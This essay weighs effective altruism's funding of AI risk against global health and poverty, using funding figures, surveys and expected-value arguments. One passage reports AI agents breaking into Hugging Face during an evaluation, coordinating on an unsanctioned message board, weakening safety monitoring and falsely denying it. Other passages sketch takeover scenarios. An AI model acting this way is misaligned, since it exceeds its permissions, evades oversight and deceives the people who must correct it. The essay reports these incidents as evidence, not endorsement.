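# Is effective altruism right to prioritize AI risk over global health and poverty?

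## How did AI risk come to rival global health in effective altruism?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others. It took shape around 2010, mainly in Oxford and the United States, and its members at first mostly recommended charities that protect poor people from malaria and other diseases that are cheap to prevent. Many of its leading figures and institutions now put much of their effort into reducing the risks of advanced AI, which they fear could kill everyone or nearly everyone.

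Histories of effective altruism usually start with a thought experiment that the philosopher Peter Singer published in 1972. You walk past a shallow pond and see a child drowning. Wading in to save the child will ruin your clothes, but almost everyone agrees that you must do it. Singer argued that distance makes no moral difference, so if a modest donation would save a child on another continent, you ought to make it.

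That duty doesn't tell you where to give. GiveWell, a charity evaluator founded in 2007, recommends health and poverty programs based on evidence of their cost-effectiveness. As Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way* (2023) recounts, Giving What We Can followed in 2009, asking people to commit a substantial part of their income. Two years later came 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice and is named for the number of hours in an average working life. All of these groups consider where the next dollar or year of work would do the most good. An enormous problem can still be a poor use of the next dollar if other people already fund it well or money can't do much about it.

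AI risk here means the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or a catastrophe of similar scale. It is one kind of existential risk, which is any risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. Longtermism is the view that protecting future generations is a key moral priority, and strong longtermism is the view that it is the most important one. Many people who work on AI risk are longtermists, but they don't have to be, since anyone who expects dangerous AI in their own lifetime has enough reason to worry about it.

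### The tower of assumptions

In *Effective Altruism Has a Novelty Problem* (2022), the writer Freddie deBoer argued that the sensible part of effective altruism is too obvious to count as a doctrine, because everyone who has ever tried to do good has wanted to do it well. He called the distinctive part crazy, citing insect sentience and a proposal to wipe out predators for the sake of their prey. He blamed the movement's social incentives, which in his view reward people for being interesting.

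Scott Alexander's *Effective Altruism As A Tower Of Assumptions* (2022) replies to deBoer. Alexander, a blogger with a large following among effective altruists, pictures the movement as a building. Its foundation is the drowning child argument and a commitment to give a regular share of one's time or money (traditionally 10% of income) and make it go as far as it can. Particular causes sit higher up, with speculative ones such as AI at the top. Someone can reject the top floor and leave the rest standing, though everything depends on the foundation. A person who thinks AI risk is silly can still give to help farm animals, or, if that seems silly too, to help poor people abroad or near home. Alexander also asks why so few people act on the ideas at the bottom if they are as obvious as deBoer claims.

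This argument works well against anyone who cites effective altruism's focus on AI risk as a reason to give nothing. It also shows that even if AI risk is overblown, it doesn't follow that effective altruism is wrong. But the argument is about whether to give, and donors also have to choose where. A donor who spends $5,000 on malaria nets can't also spend it on AI safety research. So someone who rejects the case for prioritizing AI risk has a real complaint about money going there, even if she accepts all the more basic claims beneath it.

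It doesn't quite answer deBoer's charge about incentives either. A commenter under his essay answered it better, saying that GiveWell was directing roughly $500 million a year to deworming, malaria nets and cash transfers, while all discussion of predators had probably cost less than $500,000 in total. That settles the matter for predators, but global health spending is nowhere near a thousand times spending on AI risk.

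### How the worry reached the donors

The concern about AI came largely from the rationalists, a community that formed around the website LessWrong and that deBoer calls a kissing cousin of effective altruism. Its best-known research group was the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). For years the institute's supporters pressed GiveWell to evaluate it, and co-founder Holden Karnofsky took on the task. On GiveWell's blog (2010), he granted that AI carried enormous risks and upsides, but he did not think the institute was a strong place to give.

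In May 2012 Karnofsky explained why on LessWrong. He first set out the institute's case as he understood it. Within 20 to 100 years, the argument went, someone may build a machine far more intelligent than humans in every relevant way. It would probably pursue some fixed goal, and it would be powerful enough to reshape the world to achieve it. Human values are a tiny subset of the possible goals, so the machine would wipe us out unless its makers took great care. The most important work was therefore to develop a theory of how to give such a machine "friendly" goals.

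Karnofsky thought this would not help. Even if 100 of the world's most intelligent experts had checked a proof that a machine's goals were friendly, he put the chance of disaster above 90% if anyone switched it on, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and adjust them. He also thought the institute had overlooked a safer design, which was to build advanced AI as a tool like Google Maps instead of an agent that acts on its own conclusions. Google Maps scores routes and displays the best one, and it has no goal for which it might deceive you. He also rejected the argument that even an infinitesimal chance of the institute being right would justify a donation. But he called existential risk a "fairly promising" area for philanthropy and said he would look into it further.

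Four years later he had changed his position. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) says he had held back because so few people with relevant expertise seemed worried. He had guessed that they had good but unwritten reasons, and the difference between tools and agents looked like one of them. Then he got to know AI researchers, watched how they received Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and heard reports from a safety conference in Puerto Rico. He came to believe that no academic field covered the problem, so the experts he had been deferring to did not exist. He had also read more history of philanthropy, and found enough cases of people doing great good by foresight alone to relax his insistence on quick feedback.

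Little of this is direct evidence that AI will be dangerous. Karnofsky lost a reason for dismissing the argument, which is weaker than gaining a reason to believe it, and he said he wasn't certain the change was right. But his point about tools has held up poorly, because AI companies now deliberately build and sell agents. He had foreseen that people might build them in a race for power, but thought the remedy would then be security measures rather than a theory of friendliness.

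Karnofsky's change of mind mattered because of his position at Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in effective altruism. Open Philanthropy grew out of a GiveWell project to look at giving opportunities of any kind, and was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Karnofsky called his change of mind a major factor in Open Philanthropy's decision to take up AI risk. His 2021 blog series, "The Most Important Century", argued more broadly that AI able to automate scientific research could arrive this century and make it the most consequential in human history. He left Open Philanthropy in April 2024.

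His successor, Alexander Berger, has a similar story. Berger spent most of his career there on global health and other near-term causes, and in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) he writes that he at first doubted AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. The record of predictions gradually persuaded him. Each year he half expected progress to slow, and each year the people who expected powerful AI soon turned out to be more accurate than he was. He adds in a footnote that this kind of extrapolation is exactly how bubbles form. His reason also concerns speed more than danger. Rapid progress makes the problem more urgent, but it doesn't show that a grant can do anything about it.

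### Who now puts AI first

80,000 Hours has gone furthest in shifting toward AI. It has ranked AI as its top problem since 2016, and in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) it announced that nearly all its new effort would go to AI. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can.) It keeps its old articles online and still lists jobs outside AI, with a higher bar for including them, but it now does little or no research into other careers. The group calls the move a bet that might fail. In January 2026 it changed the announcement's forecast of AGI from by 2030 to "within the next decade", because its staff now think AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than earlier.

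The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the movement's conferences, supports its local groups and hosts its main online forum, but it declines to pick a cause. Its chief executive, Zach Robinson, wrote in *CEA will continue to take a principles-first approach to EA* (2024) that "EA is not AI safety." The centre's chief of staff repeated the line after the 80,000 Hours announcement. *Building sustainable momentum* (2026), the centre's latest progress report, calls recommitting to the principles-first approach the first major strategic decision of Robinson's tenure.

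In practice, the centre still leans toward AI. At its main conferences in 2023, 64% of the cause-specific main-stage sessions dealt with existential risk and 21% with global health and development. Robinson expects AI safety to keep getting the most attention. He admits that the centre's way of deciding such things has a weakness, because it gives weight to the views of heavily involved people and then invites more people like them, who confirm the original view.

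In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025), William MacAskill, the Oxford philosopher who co-founded Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours, argues that the movement should treat a good transition to a world with AGI as "a major focus (but far from the only focus)". That would include neglected questions such as the welfare of AI systems and the concentration of power in a few hands. He doesn't want the movement to fade into the AI safety field or retreat to its original causes. He would keep global health among its causes, and he wants the movement to hold up if AGI doesn't arrive within ten years, which he thinks quite possible.

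When Open Philanthropy split off from GiveWell, it took the search for more speculative opportunities with it, and GiveWell kept to programs with measurable effects. According to GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), its research team has grown from 38 to 79 people in two years, and it expects its grants in 2026 to approach or exceed $1 billion, compared with $418 million in 2025.

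### Where the money goes

The statements above suggest a movement that has turned to AI. The money suggests something more like a tie, and a recent one.

Lucas Moore (2026) of Giving What We Can, in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, estimates how more than 70 organizations divided about $2 billion in 2025. Moore made the estimate with an AI model's help and calls it "a rough look". The column for catastrophic risks includes engineered pandemics as well as AI.

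| Money moved in 2025 | Global health | Global catastrophic risks | Animal welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| All organizations (about $2 billion) | about 50% | about 30% | about 10% |
| Coefficient Giving (about $1 billion) | about 35% | about 50% | about 10% |
| All except Coefficient Giving | about 70% | about 10% | about 5% |
| All except Coefficient Giving and GiveWell | about 40% | about 20% | about 10% |

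These shares imply that Coefficient Giving supplied roughly $500 million of the $600 million that went to catastrophic risks. The shift in funding toward AI is therefore mostly one funder's decision. All other funders together still gave about seven times as much to global health as to all catastrophic risks.

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) has the best figures for AI alone. Its grants for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organizations) came to $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. The 2025 figure is close to what Moore's shares imply for Coefficient Giving's global health grants that year, so the movement's largest funder gave about equally to the two causes. In March 2026 Berger warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, but by September it was on track to pass $1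 billion. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August alone, more than in the whole of 2025, and one new organization for alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) received $160 million.

Funding for global health also surged in the same months, which shows that the funder had not given up on the cause. It had set aside $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026. In July it raised that to $1 billion, nearly as much as it had committed to them over the previous decade.

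Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) explains that the main reason for the increase is that it expects far more money to arrive from Good Ventures and other donors, some of them newly rich from AI companies. If many donors will soon compete to fund the same programs, a dollar saves more lives now, while the best opportunities are still open. Charities also need time to hire and plan before they can use larger sums.

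The second reason is the prospect of what Coefficient Giving calls transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. If it arrives soon and goes safely, the world could become so much richer that poor countries need far less aid. A fixed health budget would then do more good if the funder spent it early. Short timelines are usually an argument for AI safety, but in this case they also favor buying malaria nets this year.

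A third reason is that Good Ventures has long preferred to spend faster. GiveWell was the natural recipient because it can use large sums without requiring much extra staff at Coefficient Giving, and because the funder wanted its own funding bar (the minimum good per dollar it requires of a grant) to match GiveWell's.

Coefficient Giving calls the increase in its global health giving a one-off. *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) explains that the money it expects is the product of three guesses: what some very volatile assets will be worth, how much of that value their owners will soon give away, and what share of those gifts will go to health. Giving in 2026 may therefore be a poor guide to giving in 2028. Coefficient Giving does not call its AI budget a one-off, and the staff in charge of it say they aim to keep growing as long as they find grants worth making.

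You can't infer from this which cause Coefficient Giving thinks does more good per dollar. It tries to equalize returns within a cause, so that the last dollar does as much good in one health program as in another, but it only sometimes tries to do this between causes. To divide money between causes, it relies on worldview diversification, which Karnofsky described in 2016. A worldview is a set of debatable beliefs that favors one kind of giving, for instance that future generations matter enormously, or that a donor should trust only what trials have measured. Coefficient Giving gives each worldview it finds plausible a substantial budget and tries to do as well as possible by that worldview's standards. Karnofsky argued that nobody knows which worldview is right, and that the first $100 million spent under any of them probably does more good than the tenth $100 million.

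Splitting the money among worldviews protects against a large mistake, but someone still has to decide how much each one gets, and a donor who is confident in one worldview will see spending on the others as waste. The leadership doesn't fully agree on how far to diversify. Berger counts the safer, better-evidenced GiveWell grants as a modest extra form of diversification, while Otis Reid, who runs the health side, thinks the comparison of funding bars already accounts for that.

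### What members think

Ordinary members also give the two causes nearly equal priority. About 1,850 people answered questions about causes in the 2024 EA Survey, a recurring poll of people involved in the movement. Of these, 35% rated AI risk a top priority and 30% rated global health and poverty a top priority, while about 70% put each at or near the top. In 2015, global health had a clear lead.

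The split by involvement is sharper. The survey asked people how they would divide the movement's resources:

| Average share of resources | Longtermist causes | Near-term human causes |
|---|---|---|
| Highly engaged members | 38.9% | 29.6% |
| Less engaged members | 29.7% | 45.8% |

(The longtermist category included global catastrophic risks of every kind, and most of the remainder went to animals.)

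People who think harder about the question may come to favor prioritizing AI. Alternatively, people who aren't persuaded may leave, while those who are find jobs and friends in the movement. A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations. Some people are persuaded to change priorities, as Robinson cites a 2019 survey in which 42% of respondents had once put a different cause first. But if the unpersuaded leave, the views of the most committed members are weaker evidence for prioritizing AI than they seem.

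The survey also asked whether effects on the very long-term future matter most in doing good. Respondents split into two camps, and average agreement fell slightly between 2022 and 2024, while their rating of AI risk rose. Those who agree do rate AI risk higher, so longtermism partly explains who prioritizes it, but it can't explain the recent rise. A likelier cause is that people came to expect powerful AI within their own lifetimes, when it would also put at risk everyone GiveWell's charities are trying to save.

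## Does AI risk win if only people alive today count?

Scott Alexander made a case for AI risk based only on people alive today in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* (2022). He thought effective altruists made their case harder to accept by opening with the moral value of people in the year 30,000, when they could tell anyone under about 50 that AI might kill them and everyone they know. He also thought concern for the far future rarely changes what a careful donor should do.

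Alexander reasoned that if about 7 billion people are alive, cutting the chance of an apocalypse by one in a million saves an expected 7,000 lives (7 billion times one in a million). Charities of the kind GiveWell recommends would need about $30 million to save as many. He guessed that $30 million spent on existential risk could reduce the chance of an apocalypse by much more than one in a million. If so, it would save more lives in expectation than the same money spent on malaria nets, even counting only people alive today.

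MacAskill replied in the comments that he doubted the two outlooks agree on what to do. He called any agreement "very fragile" because it could disappear as more money went into reducing existential risk or as the evidence changed. He still thought a sane world would do far more about global catastrophes even if everyone cared only about the next 20 years. Much more money has gone into this work since then, so Alexander's calculation needs redoing.

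### The break-even sum

Suppose a donor has S dollars to spend, health charities save a life for c dollars, and N people are alive. Health charities would save S/c lives. Spending the money on AI risk would save d × N lives in expectation if it lowered the probability of extinction by d. AI spending therefore saves more lives in expectation when d is greater than S/(cN).

Coefficient Giving will spend roughly $1 billion on AI this year. At $5,000 per life saved (c), health charities would save 200,000 lives with that money. With 8.2 billion people alive today (N), AI spending has to cut the probability of extinction by about 0.0024 percentage points, or 1 in 41,000, to save as many lives in expectation.

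The $5,000 figure is consistent with GiveWell's current estimates. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* puts the average cost per life saved between $3,500 for vitamin A supplements and $5,500 for malaria nets, which gives a threshold between 1 in 29,000 and 1 in 45,000. GiveWell (2026) reports that it directed $427 million in 2025 and expects the programs to save 86,000 lives, or just under $5,000 per life.

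But those are averages over past grants, and a new donor pays for the next ones. GiveWell gives the hypothetical example of a mosquito net program that saves lives for $5,000 each in the worst-hit areas, then for $8,000 each in areas with less malaria. This year GiveWell lowered its funding bar from eight times its benchmark (the value of giving cash to very poor people) to six times, because it expects more money. As global health funding grows, saving another life costs more, so AI spending can reduce risk by less and still be the better choice. At $8,000 a life, it would need to cut the risk by only 1 in 66,000.

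Counting years of life instead of lives gives a similar answer. In July Coefficient Giving relaxed its bar for health grants from $50 to $100 per year of healthy life, so $1 billion now has to buy at least 10 million healthy years. The average living person has about 40 years left, a round figure that Nick Bostrom (2026) uses in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, so extinction would destroy about 330 billion years of life. Spending $1 billion on AI risk therefore breaks even if it reduces the chance of extinction by about 1 in 33,000. That is slightly harder to reach than the 1 in 41,000 needed when counting lives, mainly because health charities save young children, who have more years ahead of them than the average person. Under the old $50 bar, AI spending would have had to reduce the risk by twice as much.

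All these calculations add up tiny reductions in risk across everyone alive, which some moral theories reject. Contractualists hold that you must be able to justify what you do to each person it affects. Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF* applies this view to choosing causes and favors the Against Malaria Foundation. Only donors who accept adding up small chances need to ask how much risk the money removes.

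### Does AI safety spending clear the threshold?

The forecaster Eli Lifland (2022), in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, tested claims like Alexander's by estimating the cost of saving the life of someone alive today through each cause. 80,000 Hours had estimated some years earlier that an extra $100 million a year would reduce AI risk by 1%. Lifland took this as a relative reduction and assumed the spending would last 30 years, for a total of $3 billion. The philosopher Toby Ord had put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 10% over the next century, so the spending would lower that risk by 0.1 percentage points. That would save 8 million of 8 billion people in expectation, at $375 each, compared with GiveWell's figure at the time of $4,500.

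On those numbers, $1 billion cuts the risk by 1 in 3,000, more than ten times the threshold. But Lifland called the causes roughly equal, because he thought many of the estimates were too uncertain for a gap of 10 or even 100 times to mean much. He concluded that putting existential risk far ahead may require caring about future people. He also distrusted the more optimistic estimates he had heard from people in the field, since believing that your work matters helps you keep doing it.

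Another row of his table put the cost of general work on existential risk at $125 to $1,250 per life saved. A commenter under Lifland's post objected that this range came from a proposal about what funders should be willing to pay. If GiveWell announced that it would fund any program that saves a life for $500, the announcement wouldn't show that such a program exists.

Two guesses matter most here: how likely a catastrophe is, and what share of the risk money can remove. At $5,000 a life, $1 billion breaks even as follows:

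| Chance that AI kills everyone now alive | Share of that risk that $1 billion must remove |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.024% |
| 1% | 0.24% |
| 0.1% | 2.4% |
| 0.01% | 24% |

AI risk work would need to achieve little to win in the first two rows, but something close to impossible in the last. Karnofsky drew a similar distinction on his blog, Cold Takes. He would focus on AI risk even with modest estimates of how many people it affects, because he thinks the risk is very large and very neglected, but he is less convinced that such risks are worth working on if they are very small.

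Spending can also backfire, for instance by helping companies build powerful AI sooner. Suppose a grant has a 60% chance of removing some share of the risk and a 40% chance of adding the same share. Its expected benefit is then a fifth of what it would be with certain success, so every share in the table goes up fivefold. If the grant is equally likely to help or harm, its expected benefit is zero, and no amount of money is enough to meet the threshold.

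Diminishing returns may weaken the case for AI risk even more. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours commented that it might cost $10 billion to cut existential risk by one percentage point, which would save lives about 20 times more cheaply than GiveWell's top charities. The next point might cost more than $100 billion and be less than twice as cost-effective as those charities. He expected total spending over the coming decades to reach at least tens of billions, and thought someone who cares only about present people could easily prefer malaria nets.

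When Lifland wrote, $100 million a year was a large addition to the field. Coefficient Giving alone will now give about ten times that. If returns are logarithmic, as is commonly assumed, each doubling of the budget does as much good as the last, so an extra dollar does a tenth as much good once the budget is ten times larger. Lifland's $375 per life would then become $3,750, and AI's lead over GiveWell would nearly disappear.

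That may be too pessimistic. Researchers can now study AI agents that did not exist in 2022, and Bostrom argues that safety work speeds up once people have the actual system to work with. The journalist Matthew Yglesias, in *What's long-term about "longtermism"?* (2022), doubted that the field lacked money. He had never heard anyone say they were $75 million short of a plan that would probably avert extinction, and he thought such a person would easily find the money. The field has since absorbed far larger sums, but nobody has measured how much risk they have removed.

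In global health, by contrast, GiveWell's *How Much Does It Cost To Save a Life?* (2023) estimates that malaria medicine in Nigeria saves a life for about $3,000, based mostly on things that people can count or test. A month's treatment costs $1.37, and the average child gets 4.4 months of it. About 70% of malaria deaths fall in the season when children take the medicine, and GiveWell estimates that it prevents 46% of deaths. Many good studies support the program. Another grant pays for an antibiotic for infants, which cut child deaths by about 14% in a large randomized trial.

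GiveWell calls its numbers "extremely rough" and warns against taking them literally. For two malaria grants in March 2024, it estimated a cost per life saved of $3,500 in one part of Nigeria and $6,500 in Togo. But those estimates differ by less than a factor of two, while moving one row down the table above changes the value of AI spending tenfold.

Uncertainty alone doesn't make AI spending worse. Alexander thought nobody could reliably calculate effects as small as one in a million. Lifland answered that we can't avoid guessing at them, since even a day's work by an ordinary safety researcher must have some tiny expected effect. The better reason for caution is that the highest of several noisy estimates is probably too high, and many of the estimates for AI come from people who already work on it. A donor who divides them by ten for this reason, and also accounts for diminishing returns,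 would give to GiveWell.

### How likely is a catastrophe, and how soon?

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley collect several estimates of the danger from AI. Ord reached his 10% by multiplying a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 by a 20% chance that it leads to existential catastrophe. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith put the risk above 10% by 2070. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the median estimate was 5%.

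The calculation requires the chance that everyone dies, which must be somewhat lower than these estimates. The survey question covered extinction or permanent and severe disempowerment, and Ord's and Carlsmith's figures also include futures in which people survive but lose control for good. Shulman and Thornley also note that in an earlier survey, researchers' answers changed implausibly when the questions were worded slightly differently. Still, even if the chance were only a tenth of the survey's 5%, $1 billion would need to remove only about 0.5% of that risk.

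If only present people count, the date of a catastrophe also matters. People alive today will gradually die of other causes, so a disaster in 2100 would kill few of them. Shulman and Thornley calculate that people alive in 2025 would account for about 80% of the American life-years lost in a catastrophe in 2035. Lifland counted all 8 billion people as potential victims but used Ord's estimate of the risk over a century, which overstates the case for prioritizing AI if the danger comes late.

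Recent forecasts suggest that it won't come late. In the 2022 survey, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans at every task by 2059. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now expects something similar far sooner. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) reports that all its authors think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. Their forecast is about capability, so you could accept all of it and still expect things to go well. But if it is even roughly right, nearly all the people at risk are already alive.

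We can learn more about the danger itself from this year's incidents with AI agents. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The independent evaluator METR (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. In October, as ABC News reported, OpenAI described two cases in which agents weakened its safety monitoring, and one agent then falsely denied doing so.

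The usual stories of how AI could kill everyone include AIs breaking out of confinement, coordinating with each other and hiding this from overseers. After this year's incidents, it is hard to maintain that such behavior belongs mostly to thought experiments and contrived tests. But the Hugging Face agents seem mainly to have been trying to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation, which is far from trying to seize power, and the incidents don't show that AI could kill billions of people or survive a determined effort to shut it down. They are a reason to move up from the table's bottom row. They are much weaker evidence about the second column, because a failure of today's safety methods doesn't show what better ones would cost.

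### What should governments pay?

Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies spending far more to prevent catastrophes, even without counting benefits to future generations. They propose that the United States spend up to $400 billion over a decade on preventing nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They assume this would cut the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points.

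With fewer than 9 billion people in the world, each American has at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points therefore saves at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. US agencies value small reductions in the risk of death by what people will pay for them, judging for example from the extra wages paid for dangerous jobs. The lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses is $7 million per life, which makes the benefit $1.27 trillion. Discounting that by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, well above the cost. About $517 billion of it goes to Americans alive today. The paper's best guess is that the program would cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points, which would make the benefits more than five times the costs.

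The weak point is again the size of the risk reduction. The estimate rests on a thought experiment in which readers imagine a huge set of worlds like ours and are asked to agree that the program would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. That is a reasonable guess, but no one has tested it.

Even if Shulman and Thornley are right, a program can pass a government's cost-benefit test and still be a poor use of a donor's money. A government that values each citizen's life at $7 million should fund many safety measures that cost far more per life saved than malaria nets. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumption, spending $400 billion saves about 5 million lives worldwide, or one life per $80,000. Their best guess is $16,000 per life, still about three times what GiveWell's charities need. At most $10 billion of the spending is for AI safety and governance, so that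 part could be much more cost-effective than the average, but they don't estimate it separately. As Lifland says, people who want to do the most good should compare a cause with the best opportunities anywhere in the world, regardless of what the US government is willing to pay.

Both conclusions can be true because a donor is often choosing whether to give the same dollar to AI safety or malaria nets, while Congress is not. The two decisions are linked when a donor funds advocacy, since a small grant that persuades a government to spend billions on safety could do more good per dollar than the charities GiveWell recommends, even if the government's spending does not.

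### The lives that delay would cost

In his reply to Alexander, MacAskill warned that appeals to present lives could backfire. People who don't care about the far future might decide that the risk from advanced AI is small compared with what they personally stand to gain from it, and want to speed up its development.

Matthew Barnett holds roughly that position. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (Barnett, 2026) argues that AI powerful enough to kill everyone could also cure diseases and slow aging, so each year of delay means more deaths. Barnett would gladly accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but he would refuse a ten-year delay that cut it by one point, because nearly a billion people would die during the delay, and faster medical progress might have saved them.

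His examples are consistent with a simple calculation. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.76% of everyone alive. If advanced AI would prevent all those deaths from the day it arrives, a year's delay is worth it only if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than 0.76 percentage points. The real threshold is surely lower, since new treatments take years to test and distribute. But a day's delay could still lead to up to 170,000 deaths, almost as many as health charities prevent with $1 billion.

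Barnett himself thinks that extinction is very unlikely and that delay would hardly reduce the risk. He argues that planes, elevators and anesthesia became safer because people used them and fixed what went wrong, and he expects the same of AI. But this process only works if people survive the failures, so it can't correct one that causes extinction. He also wrote in January that he saw no empirical basis for thinking that the good behavior of current models is a deceptive act. An agent disabling its monitoring and denying it doesn't prove such an act, but it is a reason to be less confident than he is.

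Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. Without superintelligence, people have about 40 years left on average. With it, he supposes, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below 97%.

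The 97% depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If successful AI added only 20 years to the average life, the same formula would give 33%. The formula also counts the thousandth year of life as worth as much as the next one, but Bostrom notes that few people would flip a coin between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. It also compares only launching now with never launching.

In Bostrom's later models, people can wait while the technology gets safer. The best delay is usually a few years at most, though it is longer when the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly. In many cases he favors moving quickly until the technology exists, then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it widely, because safety research should be most productive during that pause. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in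 *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's claim is narrower than this criticism suggests, because he deliberately leaves future generations for later work.

The harm from delay is mainly a reason not to fund efforts to slow AI down, such as campaigns for a long pause. It doesn't apply to research that makes AI safer without delaying it. A funder who expects people to live 1,400 years should want a great deal of that research, because everyone has more to lose. But longer lives also make malaria nets more valuable, since a child saved by a net this year would live to see the new medicine too. Longer lives therefore don't necessarily widen AI safety's advantage over nets.

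## Does counting future generations settle the matter?

If only people alive today count, the choice between AI risk and malaria nets depends on how much danger $1 billion can remove, and nobody has measured that. MacAskill and the philosopher Hilary Greaves think counting future people settles the choice anyway. Their claim in *The case for strong longtermism* (2021) is about the most important decisions people face today, such as where to give and what career to choose. They argue that in those decisions, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, which starts about 100 years from now, and does much more good there than in the near future.

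### From the size of the future to lives per dollar

Greaves and MacAskill begin by estimating how many people are still to come. If humanity lasts about a million years, like a typical mammal species, and 10 billion people live in each century, the total is 10^14, or 100 trillion. Settling the solar system would raise that to about 10^27. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of this would dominate the average, because it adds 10^18 people to the expected total. Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate is at least 10^24. They also consider 10^18, and 10^14 for readers who want to leave out space settlement and conscious software.

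Most of what anyone does today will make no predictable difference by then. The exceptions are actions that affect whether the world enters what they call a persistent state, one it tends to stay in. Extinction is the obvious example. Another is control of the world by a superintelligent AI, acting for its own ends or for a dictator, which could last because software doesn't age and can copy itself.

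For AI, they assume that the chance this century of a catastrophe as bad as extinction is at least 0.1%, and that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. So $1 billion would lower the chance of catastrophe by at least 1 in 100,000. They estimate that malaria nets save one life per $4,000 spent.

| Expected number of future people | Lives saved per $100 on AI risk | Lives saved per $100 on nets |
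|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 1 trillion | 0.025 |
| 10^18 | 1 million | 0.025 |
| 10^14 | 100 | 0.025 |

Even in the bottom row, AI comes out ahead by a factor of 4,000. The authors admit that they have no hard evidence for the AI figures, and they say it is crucial to their argument that few people fund this work. When they wrote, Coefficient Giving was the only major foundation funding it, at under $30 million a year. Its AI budget is now over 30 times larger, so the next billion dollars probably does less good than they assumed, but it would have to do thousands of times less to close the gap. Greaves and Tarsney later pointed out in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard arguments establish only a minimal longtermism, and they left open whether a more expansive version is true.

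One of the argument's contested ethical premises is totalism, the view that a world is better the more total well-being it contains, so that adding happy people improves it. Many philosophers hold instead that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone, and people who never exist lose nothing. Greaves and MacAskill reply that an AI takeover might leave a huge population living badly, which is worse for someone. This reply supports preventing such a takeover, but it gives much less support for preventing an AI from killing everyone.

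They also assume that a life in the distant future counts as much as one today. If you discount well-being by 1% a year, a life 1,000 years from now is worth about one twenty-thousandth of a present one. And they rank options by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability.

### Why high risk shortens the future

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, accepts all of these premises for the sake of argument but disputes the arithmetic. In *High risk, low reward*, he uses a simple model in which every century of human life has the same value v and carries the same risk of extinction r. Humanity survives to the end of this century with probability 1 − r, to the end of the next with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + ... = v(1 − r)/r. If the risk is 20% per century,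 that equals the value of only four centuries.

Suppose we cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r. Our chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Surviving it is worth v/r, which is this century's value plus the expected value of all later centuries. The gain is therefore fr × v/r, or fv. Even removing all of this century's risk (f = 1) adds only one century's value. The size of the risk cancels out because a higher risk leaves more to remove but less future to save.

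This changes the comparison with nets a great deal, though it doesn't reverse it. If a century holds 10 billion lives, $1 billion of AI spending has to remove only 0.002% of this century's risk to match nets, compared with 0.024% when counting only people alive today and assuming a 10% risk. Counting future generations therefore makes the required reduction about 12 times smaller, a much weaker effect than the factors of thousands or trillions above.

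Assuming that each century is worth more than the last doesn't strengthen the case for reducing risk much if risk stays high. Cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth half as much as the present century if value grows linearly, and 4.5 times as much if it grows with the square of time. Thorstad also finds that a single action cutting risk by a tenth in every future century is worth only five-ninths of a century if value doesn't grow.

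### A short dangerous period

The best reply is that risk won't stay high. Toby Ord told the Los Angeles Review of Books that he believes this is the most dangerous period humanity will ever face. If we get through it and risk then falls to almost nothing, surviving this century is worth a great deal. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis and works out what it implies. His table gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, when risk is 20% per century during the dangerous period:

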